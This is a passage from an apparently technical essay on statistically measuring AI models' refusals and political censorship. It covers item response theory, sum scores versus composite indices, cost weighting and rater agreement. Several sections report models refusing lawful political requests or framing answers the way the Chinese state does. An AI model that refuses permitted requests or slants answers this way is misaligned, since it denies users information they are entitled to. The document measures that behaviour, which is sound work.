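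A tester can therefore divide models into a more restrictive and a less restrictive group with some confidence, but should be wary of ranking two models whose totals are close. If the graded response model holds, the tester can recover the exact guarantee by counting the responses with label *k* or higher. "Label *k* or higher" is then an item with two outcomes and a curve that never falls, so Grayson's result applies to the count. A count of refusals or of incomplete answers orders the trait exactly in this sense, while the graded average does so only approximately.

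Stout (1990) showed for two-label items, and Junker (1991) for graded ones, that the ranking by total score converges on the ranking by trait as a test gets longer. Not every item's curve has to keep rising with the trait, as long as the average curve does. Refusal benchmarks often have hundreds of prompts, more than most psychological questionnaires can include.

### The dispute over sum scores

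Psychometricians still disagree about whether researchers should add up items at all. McNeish and Wolf (2020) argued that researchers who do this assume a restrictive model in which every item is an equally good indicator, usually without testing that assumption. Widaman and Revelle defended the sum score, and both sides have since published replies.

Sijtsma and colleagues think critics have dismissed the sum score too quickly. They defend it using item response theory, which many people regard as its replacement. If a one-trait model fits the data, the ordering results justify ranking people by their totals without estimating the trait.

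They also tested the common belief that an estimate of *θ* must be better than a plain total. They generated right-or-wrong data from a model with unequal discriminations, computed both the total and an estimate of *θ*, and checked which correlated better with the true *θ*. They repeated this 100 times for each of various test lengths, sample sizes and ranges of item parameters. In many conditions the total correlated better in most of the data sets, and where it did worse, it was never much worse. When the true curves didn't have the shape that the estimation method assumed, the total was often much better. A weighted estimate is best only if the weights are right, and the researcher has to estimate those from limited data.

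This result is strong evidence against replacing totals with estimated traits by default, especially in refusal testing, where there are few models from which to estimate the weights. But the simulated data came from a single trait, so the result doesn't apply to tests whose prompts measure several unrelated habits.

McNeish (2025), in *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, has no major disagreement with the mathematics, but he worries about how researchers will use a paper that praises the sum score so highly. Sijtsma and colleagues justify the sum score by the fit of a model, and researchers may adopt the conclusion without checking the fit. Robert Mislevy, who had once listed adding up item scores among the intuitions of people without training in test theory, similarly emphasized justification. According to Sijtsma and colleagues, he considered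 the sum score scientific if its use had a scientific justification and merely intuitive otherwise.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since both accept that evidence about the items can support a total and that many researchers never collect it. McNeish's concern seems more pressing for censorship scores, because when a tester publishes only averages, nobody else can check whether one trait could have produced them. This is one reason Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should release results for each item. The argument from item response theory justifies the total only as a way of ordering people, so it does not support a claim that one model is twice as censored as another. Sijtsma and colleagues separately argue that a total can be valuable because it predicts events and behaviour that matter in practice, whether or not it is based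 on an item response model.

### Whether the trait itself has equal units

Within the model, *θ* looks like an interval scale, which would mean that it measures withholding in equal units, as the average does not. The probabilities stay the same if a tester doubles every *θ* and threshold and halves every discrimination, or adds a constant to every *θ* and threshold. But if the tester stretches only part of the scale, the formula no longer holds.

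The trouble is that the tester chose the formula. Let *τ* = exp(*θ*) and *β*ₖ = exp(*b*ₖ). The graded response model then becomes

P(label ≥ *k*) = *τ*ᵃ / (*τ*ᵃ + *β*ₖᵃ),

which gives every label exactly the same probability as before. The four trait values in the first table, 0, 1, 2 and 3, become 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. No set of labels could favour one version over the other, yet the equal steps in *θ* are very unequal steps in *τ*. A tester could even define the trait as the expected label on that one prompt, and the shrinking steps in the score would vanish by definition. The claim that the sum score compresses differences at the top therefore holds relative to *θ*, and is only as good as the reasons for preferring *θ*.

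Samejima wrote that without an outside criterion, one can rank examinee A above B and B above C, but cannot say which of the two gaps is larger. Lord showed in 1975 that the usual ability scale is one choice among many, and worked out another on which items' difficulty was unrelated to their discrimination.

Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979) gave the best-known argument on the other side. In Rasch's model, the log-odds of a response equal the person's trait minus the item's difficulty, so the two factors never interact. This is a probabilistic version of the structure Hand described, with a model's restrictiveness and a prompt's sensitivity as the two factors.

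This argument fails when prompts have unequal discriminations, because their curves cross. An open model may then be more likely to refuse the low-discrimination prompt, while a restrictive model is more likely to refuse the high-discrimination one, so the two prompts have no single order of sensitivity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found unequal discriminations on every safety benchmark they examined, which is evidence against claiming interval units for a refusal trait.

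Michell accused psychometricians of simply assuming that the attributes they study are quantities. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) replied that fitting an item response model does test the assumption, though only jointly with the model's other assumptions, as is normal in science. Michell later pointed out that, oddly, the information about distances in Rasch's model comes entirely from random errors in people's responses. Without those errors, the responses would reveal only the order of people and items.

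The probability of refusal is harder to interpret for AI models than for people. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per prompt at temperature zero, where a model's output is least random. If a model would refuse the same prompt every time, a 68% probability of refusal can't describe how often it refuses that prompt. The probability has to mean something like the share of models with the same *θ* that refuse the prompt, and the units of *θ* then depend on how varied those models are.

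An outside criterion could help, as Samejima suggested. For ability at tasks, *BRIDGE* (2026) uses the time that people need to complete them. It estimates task difficulty from AI models' successes and failures, and finds that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Each additional unit of the trait therefore corresponds to multiplying human time by a fixed amount. But someone still has to decide whether to count time or its logarithm. A forum post, *General capability*, notes that if capability were proportional to the length of task a model can complete, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all progress before it. On other indexes, progress looks linear. For refusals, the criterion might be the share of users who leave with a false belief, but nobody appears to have related a refusal trait to any such criterion.

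### Use in AI evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, uses item response theory to compare the capabilities of AI models. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fitted the simplest version, with one difficulty for each task and no discriminations, to 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model with capability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *δ*))). CAISI rescaled the results so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap multiplies the odds by roughly 13, so if DeepSeek V4 solves half the tasks at some difficulty, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of them. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier.

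This scale is closer to a sum score than it looks. CAISI weighted five domains equally, and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally. When two models attempt the same tasks, a scale fitted this way ranks them exactly as a weighted count of solved tasks would. Item response theory also expresses gaps as odds and allows comparisons between models that attempted different tasks. CAISI used the second feature to estimate DeepSeek V4's result on a cybersecurity benchmark from a subset of the tasks.

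Comparisons based on partial data are less precise. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the estimate for Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, had a wider interval than the others because it was based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

CAISI has used a plain average to measure censorship. Its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points with which the model's answers align, about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English (CAISI, 2025). CAISI warned that these scores were not directly comparable with those in its earlier report on DeepSeek, because it had since expanded both the questions and the list of talking points. An item response model can link two question sets through the questions they share, as long as those questions are scored the same way. With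 a plain average, the tester has to either retest earlier models on the new set or recompute the averages on the shared questions alone.

The research group Epoch AI applies a similar approach to whole benchmarks. Its *Methodology* describes an index that estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale.

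Item response theory can also shorten tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose prompts one at a time, each the most informative given the model's responses so far. About ten such prompts predicted the full score on three refusal benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random prompts. With fifty prompts, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Choosing prompts this way is most useful when they are expensive to run, which most refusal prompts are not.

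### Few models, many prompts, repeated samples

Exams usually have thousands of candidates and a few dozen items, but refusal tests have more prompts than models. In the ChinaBench snapshot, ten models gave sixty responses each. Fitting the graded response model to one prompt therefore means estimating four numbers from ten labels. If no model received a particular label on that prompt, at least one threshold cannot be estimated from the data. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for AI judges. If a judge gives only 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, fitting the model yields two thresholds instead of four.

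Even 192 models is a small sample by the standards of exams. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two random halves, picked the 25 most discriminating prompts from one half and re-estimated their discrimination in the other. The prompts kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench, a similar benchmark. A prompt that happens to separate a small group of models perfectly looks infinitely discriminating, so choosing the highest estimates tends to pick out such accidents. Weights based on these raw estimates would therefore largely reflect noise. Adding prior distributions, which pull extreme estimates back towards ordinary values, raised the figures to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

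Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested methods for fitting item response models in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Methods that worked at that scale could rank AI models unreliably when there were few of them or when their abilities did not follow a bell curve. Refusal data may well cover few AI models, and may well not follow a bell curve either, since heavily restricted models and open ones would form two clusters.

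The simplest item response model needs less data. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had only 17 AI models, which they treated as graders of pupils' answers. They left out discriminations because each answer would have needed its own. When they split the answers into two halves, the graders' estimated abilities correlated at above 0.99. When they split the graders instead, the estimated difficulties of the answers correlated at 0.79. A small number of AI models can therefore be enough to rank them, even though the items' parameters remain uncertain. But with equal discriminations the ability estimates mostly restate the totals, so this result supports using the sum score nearly as well.

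*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that estimates also depend on which models took part. A prompt about Tiananmen might separate models sharply in an international sample but not at all in a sample of Chinese chatbots that all refuse it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed prompts on which every model behaved alike, since these don't help distinguish models. Removing them leaves the ranking unchanged but alters every average, so a reader who wants to know how often a model refuses would need them included.

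Local independence is probably the assumption that refusal data violate most badly. Jo and Wilson argue that AI models' errors shift systematically with wording, settings and context, whereas the theory treats them as noise. A benchmark usually phrases each question only one way, so a model that reacts to a single word may get a label that has little to do with the question. A filter that blocks any mention of a banned name would cause a refusal on every prompt containing that name, whatever the model's general tendency to refuse.

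Repeated samples make this worse. Pan and Xu put each question to each model up to 100 times, which is a good way to learn how consistently a model refuses a question but a poor substitute for asking more questions. If a model always gives the same reply, counting its 100 replies as 100 independent items leaves the estimate of *θ* unchanged but makes its standard error ten times too small. If replies vary a little, so that two replies to the same question correlate at 0.8, then 100 replies carry as much information about the model's overall average as 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.8), or about 1.25, independent ones. The 14,500 replies that a model could give to 145 questions would then carry as much information as about 181 independent replies.

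Near-duplicate prompts can also distort what *θ* measures. Scores on thirty rewordings of one question about Tiananmen will agree closely, so a fitted item response model will probably assign them high discrimination, and *θ* may then measure little besides how a language model handles that question.

Cong and colleagues dealt with a similar dependence by adding a term for each pair of grader and question, which accounts for any consistent behavior by the grader on that question that its general ability doesn't explain. Verhelst and Verstralen's work suggests a simpler fix, because it shows that the partial credit model suits sums of dependent yes-or-no responses. A tester could count the refusals among a model's ten replies to a question and treat that count as one graded item instead of ten separate items.

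## One underlying trait or an index built from parts

Item response theory justifies a sum score only if one trait drives a model's labels on every prompt, but a tester who treats the sum as an index, like a price index, does not need such a trait. The two justifications need different evidence and support different claims.

### Effects of a trait and parts of an index

Psychologists call a score reflective if its parts are effects of the thing measured, and formative if its parts make up that thing. *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* (Edwards, 2011) sets out both models.

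Reflective: *x*ᵢ = λᵢξ + δᵢ

Formative: η = γ₁*x*₁ + γ₂*x*₂ + γ₃*x*₃ + ζ

In both models, *x*ᵢ is the observed score on part *i*. In the first, ξ is the latent trait, λᵢ is the strength of its effect on that part, and δᵢ is everything else that affects the part. In the second, η is the index, γᵢ is the weight of each part, and ζ is whatever the listed parts leave out. Autonomy at work fits the first model, since an employee who has it tends to agree with several statements about making their own decisions. Socioeconomic status is the usual example of the second, since people have high status because they are rich or well educated, not the reverse.

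*Comparing alternative methods of measuring cumulative risk*, a study of risks to children, quotes a test from Bollen and Diamantopoulos for distinguishing an underlying trait from an index built from parts. In that study's account, the researcher imagines a change in one part and asks whether the thing measured would probably change too. With the same labels and arithmetic, a filter that blocks any mention of a banned name distorts a score meant to measure a model's general tendency to withhold, but correctly raises a score meant to total what users are denied.

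The parts of a reflective score should correlate because they share a cause. They are also interchangeable, so a tester can drop one without changing what the score means. Dropping a part of a formative score can change its meaning. The parts of a formative score also need not correlate, so *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* rejects internal consistency as a test of its validity. If refusals about elections are unrelated to refusals about history, that counts against a tester's claim to measure one trait, but it isn't a problem for a tester who is adding up losses. Edwards warns against concluding that a score must be formative because its parts correlate poorly, since it may be a badly designed reflective score.

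Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, date the wide interest in the formative kind from a 1991 article by Bollen and Lennox, and they divide it further into two. In the first, the parts cause a latent variable and belong to the same concept, as divorce and job changes do for exposure to stress. In the second, the parts are composite indicators, which enter a weighted sum that has no remainder ζ. Their coefficients are chosen weights rather than estimates of causal effects, and the parts need not share a concept. A censorship index is a composite in this sense.

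Edwards rejects formative measurement altogether. A sum of unlike things is ambiguous, he argues, in the same way as a survey question that asks for one rating of three different things. Its meaning also depends on how much each part varies. With two parts and no remainder, the variance of the index is

V(η) = γ₁²V(*x*₁) + γ₂²V(*x*₂) + 2γ₁γ₂C(*x*₁, *x*₂),

where V is variance and C is covariance, so a part that varies a lot can dominate the index even if its weight is small. He also objects that a part cannot cause the whole it belongs to, and that weights estimated from data change with the outcomes a researcher includes in the analysis.

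The last two objections apply to statistical models that treat the parts as causes and estimate the weights. A tester who chooses the weights in advance and claims no causal relation avoids both. The ambiguity and the effect of unequal variance are still problems in refusal data.

### How a single trait would show in the data

A dimensionality check estimates how many latent traits a statistical model needs to predict the labels well. A prompt shows differential item functioning if two groups of AI models with the same trait value *θ* have different probabilities of receiving a label, meaning that P(label | *θ*, group 1) differs from P(label | *θ*, group 2) at some value of *θ*. If one trait fully accounts for the labels, knowing who built an AI model should not help predict how it will respond once we know its *θ*.

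In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), Stewart, Botter and colleagues ran both checks on refusals of harmful requests. They began with four datasets from HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark suite, but nearly every model passed nearly every item on three of them, which left little variation to analyse. They therefore used the fourth, HarmBench, where the average pass rate was 67%. Their data covered 81 models and 398 prompts, and a response passed only if two AI judges both gave it a perfect safety score.

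To check dimensionality, they hid a fifth of the responses, fitted statistical models to the rest, and compared the models' predictions for the hidden ones. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −log(*p*) over the hidden responses, where *p* is the probability the statistical model gave to the actual response. A lower log-loss is better. The last column converts the log-loss back into a typical probability, the geometric mean of *p*.

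| Statistical model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One trait | 0.470 | 63% |
| One trait, plus a minimum pass probability for each prompt | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three traits, by type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven traits, by topic of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

The three types are direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The traits for direct and embedded requests correlated at 0.79, but the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that the copyright trait differs because a model can only reproduce text it has memorised, regardless of how readily it refuses. When they removed the copyright prompts, two traits still predicted better than one in every split of the data, but by much less (0.278 against 0.293). Most of the problem with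 using a single trait therefore came from the copyright prompts, which a designer could have scored separately.

For the second check, they compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They estimated each model's overall tendency to refuse, sorted the models into three bands, and compared the two developers' pass rates on each prompt within each band. They set the cutoff for a meaningful difference by simulating 5,000 datasets in which the developer had no effect. Thirteen prompts exceeded the cutoff. When they matched models on their tendency to refuse the relevant type of request rather than all requests, only one prompt did.

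Stewart and colleagues leave open whether the developers differ only because the overall score mixes three tendencies. The narrower matching uses the prompts under test, so it could hide a real difference between developers. The groups are also small, and models from one developer share much of their training. In their other comparison, closed models averaged 0.78 and open-weight models 0.51, yet no prompt showed differential functioning. A large gap in averages is compatible with one trait, since one group may have more of it.

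Political refusals are a starker example. Liu and colleagues asked models for help with the same political activity set in China, in a foreign democracy or in a fictional place. Chinese-developed models refused 24% of the foreign versions, and a separate group of open-weight models refused 22%. On the versions set in China, the Chinese-developed models refused 86% and the other group 37%. One Chinese model, Kimi, drew up a plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese it declined and pointed the user to official channels. These figures are averages over a few models rather than comparisons of matched pairs. Still, it is hard to see how a single general tendency to withhold could produce a 49-point gap between groups that differ by only 2 points on the foreign versions.

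Translation can cause the same problem. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested whether questions are as difficult in other languages as in English, after adjusting for each language's overall difficulty. On average, 32% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 48% of those in MGSM, a mathematics test, were not. These tests measure ability and their right answers are the same in every language, so I would not expect political prompts to be any more consistent across languages.

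### One trait for harmful requests, several for censorship

The best evidence for a single trait comes from Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They collected 1.9 million responses to harmful requests in ten languages and 18 categories of harm. The first dimension in the data was 7.4 times as large as the second, well above the ratio of 3 that they required before treating refusal as one trait. Models that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others. On a second dataset the ratio was only 3.3, which they call borderline. The study also covered only 16 models, tested in 61 configurations, and used only harmful requests.

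The results differ when the prompts are more varied. Across eight safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted badly, while three explained 77% and fitted well. Models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless requests that merely look harmful, which suggests a general strictness and supports counting refusals. But strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.01. A scale that combines false answers and refusals may therefore be adding two unrelated habits, although the truthfulness benchmarks were not about political censorship.

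Slanted framing can even increase while refusals decrease. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested nine models that accept both images and text. Prompting in Chinese made all nine more likely, by 3 to 26 percentage points, to frame an answer the way the Chinese state does. Yet the overall refusal rate was slightly lower in Chinese, and several models refused more in English. If one trait caused both refusal and slanted framing, a change of language that strengthened the trait should have increased both.

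The most useful political data come from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the source of the figure Suzor reported. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, sent ten models seven types of request about leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions and classified 13,524 responses. Five jurisdictions, including China and Thailand, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, including Japan and Chile, have no such laws or hardly enforce them.

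| Request | Prompt templates | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or satirical poem | 2 | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 3 | 41% | 41% |
| Justification or satire involving violence | 2 | 94% | 92% |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. On its own, this isn't evidence against a single trait, because the jurisdiction is a feature of the prompt. One trait could produce the whole table if flyers about restrictive governments have lower thresholds for refusal.

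A single trait cannot so easily explain why the ranking of models changes between types of request. If one trait determined the likelihood of refusal, the model with more of it would be more likely to refuse every prompt. Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests for critical material, while Llama 4 Maverick refused none for permissive jurisdictions and 30% for restrictive ones. Llama also refused more of the requests involving violence, 91% compared with Gemini's 72%. The order reversed when the models were asked for opinions. Llama almost never refused, while Gemini was one of the two most reluctant models and gave a clear yes or no less than half the time for most jurisdictions. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because each model answered hundreds of requests of each type.

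The opinion requests may measure political neutrality more than censorship. The Board counted a reply as a refusal if it presented both sides about equally without answering yes or no, and Anthropic says it trains its models to be even-handed. A refusal count also records DeepSeek-V3 as completely open on the 60 opinion requests about China because it answered all of them, even though every answer favoured the authorities.

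### How the prompt mix decides the total

The Board reported the three types separately. Had it pooled them, with two, three and two templates, the refusal rate would have been

(2 × 14 + 3 × 41 + 2 × 94) / 7 ≈ 48%

for permissive jurisdictions and about 54% for restrictive ones. The finding that models refuse criticism of restrictive governments more than twice as often would have shrunk to a difference of about a tenth. With six templates for critical material and one for opinions, the same models would have scored 18% and 35%.

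The mix of prompts can also change which model has the higher total. Averaged over both kinds of jurisdiction, Llama's refusal rate was 15 points higher than Gemini's on critical requests and 19 points higher on violent ones. Suppose that Gemini's rate was 60 points higher on opinion requests, and that a tester splits the other prompts evenly between critical and violent requests. If *p* is the share of opinion requests, Gemini has the higher total when 60*p* is greater than 17(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 22%. In the Board's design *p* was 43%, so Gemini would have the higher total if its refusal rate on opinion requests exceeded Llama's by more than about 23 points.

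Edwards's point about variance applies here too. Eight of the ten models refused at least 91% of the requests involving violence, so those requests add nearly the same amount to most models' totals and do little to separate them, even though they make up two-sevenths of the test. Even with equal weights, the opinion requests do far more to separate the models, because some models almost always answered them and others mostly refused.

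Language works the same way. On CAISI's measure of agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, the "CCP alignment score", Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. If a share *p* of the prompts is in Chinese, the pooled score is 7 + 19*p*:

| Prompts in Chinese | Pooled score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 16.5% |
| 90% | 24.1% |

CAISI scores each language separately, which seems right, because a combined score of 16.5% would not describe what someone who uses only one language sees. Ratios call for the same caution. In its earlier evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as American models did, but a different set of questions could have given a different ratio.

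Translating prompts may change how models rank as well as their scores. Zhang and colleagues tested only harmful requests and found that GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, whereas Grok models failed most in English. Switching from English to Swahili would therefore tend to make GPT models fail more and Grok models fail less.

### Weights as costs

The categories can still be summed without measuring a single trait if each is weighted by the loss it causes. A household's losses from theft and flooding have no common cause, but it makes sense to add them because both are measured in pounds.

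For a censorship score, let *q*ᵢ be the share of a user's prompts that are like prompt *i*, let *p*ᵢₖ be the probability that the model's reply gets label *k*, and let *c*ᵢₖ be the loss to the user from that reply. The expected loss per prompt is then the sum of *q*ᵢ*p*ᵢₖ*c*ᵢₖ over all prompts and labels. This is a weighted average of the labels that makes the prompt mix and the spacing between labels explicit. Whoever builds the score has to defend both choices, and the prompt mix should match the user's own.

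The losses assigned to responses need to be more than an ordering, and a well-known method derives them from a person's choices between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if those choices meet a few consistency conditions, one can assign numbers to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the better average. The numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so they form an interval scale, and it is meaningful to say that one model has a higher average loss than another. If a full answer is assigned zero loss, it is also meaningful to say that one model's average loss is twice another's. Each average is then a difference from the value of a full answer, and the ratio of two differences stays the same under any change from *x* to *ax* + *b*.

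To assign severity scores, a tester could first ask the person which kind of reply is worst and score it 1, with a full answer scored 0. Suppose the worst reply is an answer with key omissions. The tester then offers a choice between a certain refusal and a gamble that gives the incomplete answer with probability *r* and a full answer otherwise. The gamble's expected score is *r* × 1 + (1 − *r*) × 0 = *r*. If the person finds the two options equally good when *r* is 0.4, a refusal scores 0.4.

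That answer would be reasonable for a reader who wants facts, since a refusal is easier to notice than an omission. An auditor who checks whether a model declines lawful requests might judge the refusal worse, because it is unambiguous and an omission could be mere brevity. The table applies one invented set of penalties for the reader and another for the auditor to models A and B, whose ranking has already proved sensitive to the spacing between categories.

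| Label | Reader's cost | Auditor's cost | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Key omissions | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 35 |
| Evasion | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 30 |
| Refusal | 0.4 | 1 | 30 | 5 |

The reader's average penalty is 0.195 with A and 0.52 with B, so the reader should choose A. The auditor's is 0.34 with A and 0.30 with B, so the auditor should record A as slightly worse. They agree on all the facts, so more data on refusals would not make their rankings match.

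Harm to the reader also doesn't follow the order of the four-category scale, since a refusal is the least harmful of the three failures. A score weighted by harm doesn't need the first premise, and it can include false answers with their own weight.

A cruder method is to ask how many refusals would be as bad as one invented biography. For Pan and Xu's data, the tester would only need to know whether the answer is above or below 1.67, the point where DeepSeek overtakes BaiChuan. Unlike the gambles, this method assumes that ten refusals are ten times as bad as one.

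Neither method is easy to use. The economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s that people's choices between gambles often break the consistency conditions. People also have to judge an omission they would never notice in real life, so the tester has to describe it to them. And the theory gives no common unit for comparing how bad an outcome is for different people, so averaging over many readers requires a convention, such as giving everyone's worst outcome the same score.

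Health researchers use such weights despite facing similar problems. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* uses the EQ-5D as its example of a multidimensional measure. The EQ-5D covers several aspects of health, such as mobility and pain, and researchers commonly weight the answers by asking members of the public how many years of life they would give up to avoid a given state of health. The total can be useful in choosing between treatments even if mobility and pain don't reflect one trait.

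Assigning a loss to each category also answers part of Edwards's objection. The total now has a definite meaning, the expected loss to a stated kind of user, and is not meant to measure anything inside the model. But he is still right that nobody can tell from the total which part produced it, so a developer who wants to fix the problem needs the separate rates.

### Compensation and sensitivity analysis

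In a sum, a good result on one part can make up for a bad result on another. Researchers who study indices call this compensation. *Freedom on the Net*, an annual report by the American organisation Freedom House, gives each country up to 25 points for access to the internet, 35 for freedom from limits on content and 40 for users' rights. A country with 25, 25 and 10 points and a country with 10, 20 and 30 both total 60, and Freedom House would class both as "partly free", even though the first has excellent internet access but treats its users harshly, while the second has worse access but treats its users better.

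When the Oversight Board chose its jurisdictions, it looked in particular at three of the report's questions, which concern legal protection for online speech and punishment for it. That was sensible, because a country's broadband does not affect whether it jails its critics, yet the score for one can offset the score for the other in the total.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) is a standard guide to building indices of this kind. The weights in a sum determine how much of one component offsets a given amount of another, though they are easy to misread as measures of importance. If a censorship index gives equal weight to history and to current leaders, one extra full answer about a past emperor offsets one extra refusal about a president.

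A tester who doesn't want a high rate on one topic to fully offset a low rate on another can use the geometric mean instead of the ordinary average. Suppose one model fully answers 90% of questions about history and 10% about current leaders, and another fully answers 50% of each. Both have an ordinary average of 50%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two rates multiplied together, is 30% for the first model and 50% for the second. If either of a model's rates were zero, its geometric mean would be zero.

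The better formula depends on the purpose. If the weights measure a user's actual losses, full compensation is correct, because they already set how much of one loss equals a given amount of another. An auditor checking whether a model completely blocks any lawful topic should allow no compensation, and would do better to report the result for the worst topic.

Sensitivity analysis means changing the doubtful choices and seeing whether the result changes. For a censorship score, a tester can vary the weights within a defensible range, leave out each topic in turn, and report how often two models swap places. Leaving out topics is at least as important as changing the weights. *BenchScope* (2026) tested a ranking of 4,576 language models based on six capability benchmarks and found that, overall, the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights. The original leader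 ranked only 441st in mathematics. Moderate changes to the weights produced a new leader 19% of the time, and very uneven weights did so 63% of the time. Dropping one largely redundant benchmark moved the original leader to fourth place.

The choice of models can matter as much. Liu and colleagues estimated that the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider for political requests than for other requests. When they left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the estimate fell to about −1.

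In the Oversight Board's data, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more often than Llama 4 Maverick on critical material, opinions and violence. Its overall refusal rate is therefore higher in any mix of the three types, as long as the prompts within each type stay the same.

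## What agreement between raters shows

The fourth premise of the argument for a single score is that the labels are reliable. Testers usually support this premise by having two judges label the same responses and reporting a coefficient of agreement. But the coefficient can be high even when the judges disagree about most of the evasive answers.

### Kappa, weighted kappa and alpha

Suppose two judges label the same 100 responses as complete, evasive or denial, the labels that SpeechMap uses.

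| | Judge 2: complete | Judge 2: evasive | Judge 2: denial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1: complete | 55 | 5 | 0 | 60 |
| Judge 1: evasive | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Judge 1: denial | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 60 | 15 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 55 + 5 + 20 = 80 responses, but some of that agreement could be luck. Two judges who gave out labels at random in these proportions would agree 0.60² + 0.15² + 0.25² = 44.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

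κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.445) / (1 − 0.445) = 0.64

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Plain kappa counts a confusion of complete with denial as no worse than a confusion of complete with evasive. Cohen's weighted kappa, from 1968, gives each pair of labels *i* and *j* a penalty *w*ᵢⱼ:

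weighted κ = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*p*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*p*ᵢ*q*ⱼ)

In this formula, *p*ᵢⱼ is the share of responses that judge 1 labels *i* and judge 2 labels *j*, *p*ᵢ is the share of all responses that judge 1 labels *i*, and *q*ⱼ is the share that judge 2 labels *j*. The weights are usually linear, which makes a two-step disagreement count twice as much as a one-step disagreement, or quadratic, which makes it count four times as much.

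| Weights | Penalty for one step, two steps | Observed average penalty | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 0.20 | 0.555 | 0.64 |
| Linear | 1, 2 | 0.20 | 0.855 | 0.77 |
| Quadratic | 1, 4 | 0.20 | 1.455 | 0.86 |

The observed penalty is the same in every row because the judges never confuse a complete answer with a denial. Only the penalty expected by chance grows. The coefficients are higher only because the judges avoid a mistake that few people would make.

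*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* reproduces the guidelines of Landis and Koch, under which 0.64 and 0.77 count as "substantial" agreement and 0.86 as "almost perfect". But the two judges each call 15 responses evasive and agree on only five, when chance alone would produce about two. Kappa is 0.22 if we merge the other two labels and ask only whether a response is evasive. It is 0.79 for complete answers against the rest and 0.73 for denials against the rest. A tester who reports only the share of complete answers can therefore rely on these judges much more than one who reports the share of evasions.

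Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, recommend weighted kappa for ordered labels. They found that 20 to 100 cases are enough to apply it validly, depending on the number of categories, but estimates from samples that size can still be imprecise. With 100 responses, a 95% interval for the unweighted kappa of 0.64 runs from roughly 0.50 to 0.78.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of judges and to data with missing labels. It is

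α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the average distance between two labels for the same response and *D*ₑ is the average distance between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool. The tester chooses the distance function. For the table above, alpha is 0.64 if all disagreements are equally distant and 0.86 if distance is the square of the number of steps.

### The spacing assumption returns

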